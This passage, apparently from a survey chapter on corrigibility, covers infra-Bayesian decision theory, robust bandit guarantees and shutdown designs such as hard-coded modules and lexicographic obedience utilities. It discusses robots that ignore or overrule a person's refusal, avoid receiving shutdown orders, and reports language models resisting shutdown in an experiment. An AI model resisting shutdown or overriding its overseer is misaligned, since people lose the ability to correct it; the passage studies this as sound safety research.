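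Suppose a plan is worth 10 to Harriet if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot is 90 percent sure that she likes it. Before she answers, going ahead has an expected value of 8. The robot can't tell whether she means her answers literally or ironically, so it allows for any error rate in them from 5 to 95 percent. After either answer, the probability that she likes the plan could then be anything from 32 to 99.4 percent. At the low end, the expected value of going ahead is −3.6, so a robot that plans for the worst case drops the plan whatever she says, and if it foresees this, it would rather not hear her answer.

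The off-switch argument treats Harriet's answer as free and useful evidence. One of Neth's objections is that a robot with imprecise beliefs may refuse free evidence. Robots that follow other decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse it, because they give extra weight to the risk of being misled. Neth thinks the reply that designers shouldn't build such robots is reasonable but has drawbacks, because many people dislike risk and ambiguity themselves and might want machines to do the same.

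The plan that is best before the robot sees the evidence can also differ from the choice that is best afterward, a problem called *time inconsistency*. Before Harriet answers, the robot's best plan is to go ahead whatever she says, because that is worth 8 at every error rate in the set. Once she has answered, the best choice under the maximin rule is to stop. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains that the right approach depends on whether the imaginary adversary knows the evidence when it chooses the distribution. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes one game for each case. If Harriet's error rate is fixed, the adversary can't choose it after seeing her answer, so the robot should stick to its original plan.

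Some maximin robots will still ask the human despite dilation. If every error rate in the set is below 50 percent, a rejection always lowers the probability that she likes the plan and an approval always raises it. A robot that has committed to obeying her also doesn't recalculate after she answers. The human model therefore has to imply at least that her answers are right more often than wrong.

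### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision-making for machines whose hypotheses can't describe the world completely. It combines the maximin rule with an update rule that avoids time inconsistency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes and implements a version for problems with finitely many outcomes.

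The theory replaces each probability distribution in a credal set with an *affine measure*, which consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a plan with utility f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

A set of affine measures is an *infradistribution*, and the machine scores a plan by the lowest value that any measure in the set gives it. If every λ is 1 and every b is 0, this is the ordinary maximin rule.

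The offset matters when the machine updates. After an observation, the machine removes from each measure the possibilities that the observation rules out. It then adds to the offset the expected utility that its plan would have earned in those possibilities.

In the example of the ironic answers, the robot planned to go ahead whatever Harriet said. The table shows the calculation for the case where she says no, at the two extreme error rates. Each contribution is already weighted by its probability.

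| | 5% error rate | 95% error rate | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From going ahead after "no" | −0.5 | 8.5 | |
| Offset: from going ahead after "yes" | 8.5 | −0.5 | |
| Total if the robot goes ahead now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total if the robot stops now | 8.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Going ahead has the higher worst-case total, so the robot keeps to its plan. The update's final step rescales the values without changing their order. The robot is now consistent, but it overrules Harriet's refusal. Infra-Bayesian updating makes a robot carry out the plan it thought best in advance, and whether that plan involves obeying Harriet depends on what the robot assumes about her answers.

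Infra-Bayesian robots can combine hypotheses in two ways. In a *classical mixture*, the robot weights the hypotheses and averages over them, as in Bayesian reasoning. In a *Knightian mixture*, it assigns no weights and plans for the worst one. A designer could use a classical mixture for Harriet's taste in hotels, which there is plenty of data on, and a Knightian mixture for the kinds of mistakes she might make. With only classical mixtures of single measures, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, and Aryal and colleagues' implementation behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four such tests.

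### Guarantees for learners with incomplete hypotheses

The main theorems in this area concern *bandit problems*, in which a machine repeatedly chooses an action, sees the outcome and receives a reward. In the simplest version, each action has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. Kosoy replaces this distribution with a credal set, which is also fixed but unknown. In every round, an adversary may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

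Kosoy gives the example of a system that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a stable average number of leisure trips, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema may depend on the weather, the films on offer and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split completely open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a similar example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe objects well enough, but people may change their behaviour in response to the robot, and it can describe them only by a set of distributions.

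In these theorems, regret over T rounds is

T · V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the highest reward per round that a machine could guarantee if it knew the true credal sets. Kosoy proves that, for a large class of such problems, an algorithm can keep regret roughly proportional to √T. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T. If the adversary isn't trying to do harm, the machine may earn more than V*.

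The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It rates each one pessimistically, by the reward the machine could guarantee if that hypothesis were true, then optimistically acts as if the highest-rated one is true. It repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the results could rule out a substantial part of the set. The machine either gets at least the guaranteed reward, and so loses little, or learns something from the shortfall.

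Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks with several steps. For one standard kind of task, they reduce regret's growth from T^(2/3) to √T. Ignoring constants, this makes the average shortfall after a million rounds on the order of a thousandth instead of a hundredth. For linear bandits, regret grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the model class instead of the square of that number. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

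Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that a machine can solve in polynomial time, again with regret roughly proportional to √T. In this case, the set of possible actions and the set of possible outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient learners.

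These guarantees concern benefit rather than deference, and they are hard to apply to an assistance game for two reasons. First, the machine has to know how the reward depends on its action and the outcome it sees, but a robot assisting Harriet doesn't know what she values. Her ratings could serve as outcomes, but then the designer needs a model of how they relate to her preferences. Second, the guarantees assume that the credal set for each action stays the same throughout, so no early mistake can permanently remove good options. If some mistakes are irreversible, a robot that tries the most promising hypothesis first could do lasting damage.

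### Whether the class has to contain the truth

A Bayesian robot can go badly wrong if none of its hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Pathak argue that using a credal set does more than move this problem, because their hypotheses are *partial specifications*. A hypothesis might be that Harriet is wrong about prices at most 20 percent of the time, with everything else about her left open. Such a hypothesis is true of many different people, and several can be true of Harriet at once. Appel and Kosoy note that a good learner gets an average reward at least about as high as the best one guaranteed by any true hypothesis.

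This is an advantage when the robot deals with people, since nobody can write down a complete model of a person. Kosoy and Pathak also point to a problem that arises when two learners model each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may not belong to that class. If Alice's strategy is in the class that Bob considers, Bob's may then fall outside the class that Alice considers. A robot and a person who are learning about each other face this problem.

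But at least one hypothesis still has to be true, and a vaguer hypothesis guarantees less. Although the robot can leave a great deal unspecified, someone has to set limits on the possible outcomes. In the hotel example, the robot switches itself off if the bound on utilities is above about 3,000. With a bound of 1,000 it defers, but its guarantee fails if worse outcomes are possible. If a tenth of bookings were really worth −5,000, asking would lose about 10 on average, although the robot calculated a gain of at least 10.

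### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

The 2026 experiments tested the theory on small problems. In one, Aryal and colleagues had agents choose between an arm that gives a reward 30 to 70 percent of the time and another that does so 40 to 80 percent of the time. An unknown process could change the exact rates at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. A Bayesian agent's choice depended on its prior. The Bayesian agents tested were certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

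In another experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for the arms but a Knightian mixture for whether the world was safe or risky. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated highest.

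| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Knightian mixture protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a terrible prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of disaster per pull, so in a typical safe world the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and never learned that the world was safe enough to take the better one.

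With those figures, pulling the trapped arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. An agent that has found the better-paying arm should avoid it if the chance of a risky world is above 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that put the chance at 5 percent would therefore have avoided the arm from then on, even though its estimate was far below the true share of 99 percent. As with deference, a wrong prior does harm only when it falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the true chance. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to know which side the true chance is on, but it always behaves as if the world were risky.

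Aryal and colleagues also tested the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. An open box contains $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. The agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy, whenever the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate. Responses to the agent's policy matter for assistance because a person who knows how a robot interprets her may change how she acts. However, the agent was given the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs, so the test required no learning.

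None of these experiments involved people, and all of them used single-step tasks. They show that a machine can do the calculations, but not how pessimistic an assistant could be and still be useful.

### Robots that don't trust their own updating

Even a robot with a single precise prior might refuse free evidence if it isn't certain that it will update correctly. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is not computable for some continuous quantities, and approximating it can be intractable. For any positive chance of updating wrongly, there is some decision in which the robot does better by not looking at the evidence.

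In Neth's hotel example, a truthful answer raises the expected value from 40 to 40.5. Suppose the robot thinks there is a chance d that it will draw the opposite conclusion from the answer and act on it. Looking at the answer is then worth 40.5 − 41d, which is below 40 if d is more than about 1.2 percent. The same limit applies to Harriet's error rate, because it makes no difference whether she gives the wrong answer or the robot misinterprets the right one.

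Neth acknowledges that which of these problems arises depends on how the designer builds the off switch. If the switch carried out the human's decision directly, only her mistakes would matter, because the effect of her decision wouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs.

Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a robot that learns with imprecise probabilities from one that learns about imprecise preferences. They accept ordinary learning with precise probabilities, but consider it unrealistic to assume that a person has a single precise utility function. Their robot can therefore represent Harriet's inability to compare two hotels without needing a credal set for its own beliefs. Their simulated robots managed with approximate updating, but they concede that nobody yet knows how a machine should keep updating when its description of the world may itself have to change.

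### A shutdown command that the robot doesn't interpret

A robot could also obey a shutdown order without treating it as evidence about the human's preferences. The order could then still work even if the prior, the human model and the robot's reasoning were all wrong.

In Carey's example of a possible sign error, the best average payoff was −1.05, because a faulty robot ignored shutdown orders. If the robot's code forces it to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If she also asks for the risky option when she knows it is good, and lets the robot continue, the average rises to 1.45.

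With this approach, the robot doesn't need to know how often she errs, but she does need to notice the problem before the harm occurs, know that stopping is better, and be able to send the order. In this example, the better strategy would still leave her better off on average if she missed just over half of the times she should stop the robot. But if the plan were fast or complicated, she might miss nearly all of them.

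Since a robot might still avoid receiving the order, Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could verify rigorously. The rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of possible actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't provide one. Verifying a small module is surely easier than verifying a theory of human preferences, but the incentives depend on the whole robot.

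### Lexical priority for shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues try to supply the missing incentive by changing the robot's utility function. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown when the person orders one, never causes a shutdown when she doesn't, and judges its tasks independently of the switch. They prove that, with an ordinary utility function, the value of being off must depend on her order. The robot has to prefer shutting down if she says "shut down" and staying on if she says "stay on".

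Suppose the designer adds a bonus for obeying the order. If each hotel booking is worth between −40 and 60, a bonus just above 100 is enough to make the robot obey when it has one booking to make, since disobeying could gain at most 100. With three bookings, disobeying could gain up to 300, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would cover every case, but the robot could no longer choose between two plans that both obey, because both would have infinite utility.

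Benavoli and colleagues solve this with *lexicographic* utilities. The robot first compares plans by whether they obey the order and uses task utility only to break ties, so no number of good bookings can make up for one act of disobedience. They advise designers to build in the obedience layer and let the robot learn only its task utilities. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, a robot that tries to learn the obedience layer may conclude that she always prefers it on, or always off.

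Their model also assumes that people make mistakes about tasks but not about the shutdown order. They consider this reasonable because the order is simple. This is weaker than assuming perfect judgement about every plan, but people press wrong buttons, and the rule gives a mistaken order the same absolute priority as a sincere one. The two-year-old passenger could stop the self-driving car on the freeway if it followed this rule. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the surrounding system has to make shutdown safe, as an aircraft does by having a qualified pilot ready when the autopilot disengages.

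Uncertainty about consequences is harder to handle. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that gives absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. They regard obeying a shutdown order as easier, since the robot can be clear about what the order requires. But a real robot might fail to hear the order. If it ranks plans first by the probability of obeying, it would give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in its chance of hearing the order. In their model, the robot always receives the order correctly, so this problem doesn't arise.

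Current language models don't treat shutdown instructions this way. In the experiment that Benavoli and colleagues cite, researchers put an instruction to allow shutdown either in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take precedence, or in the user's message. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt. Building lexicographic utilities into such a model remains an open problem.

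The hard-coded and lexicographic rules both cover only the orders a person gives. A robot that follows either rule perfectly may still book the hotel without asking, and Harriet can't stop a booking she doesn't know about. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot decides whether to ask by comparing task utilities, so its decision still depends on its prior and its human model.
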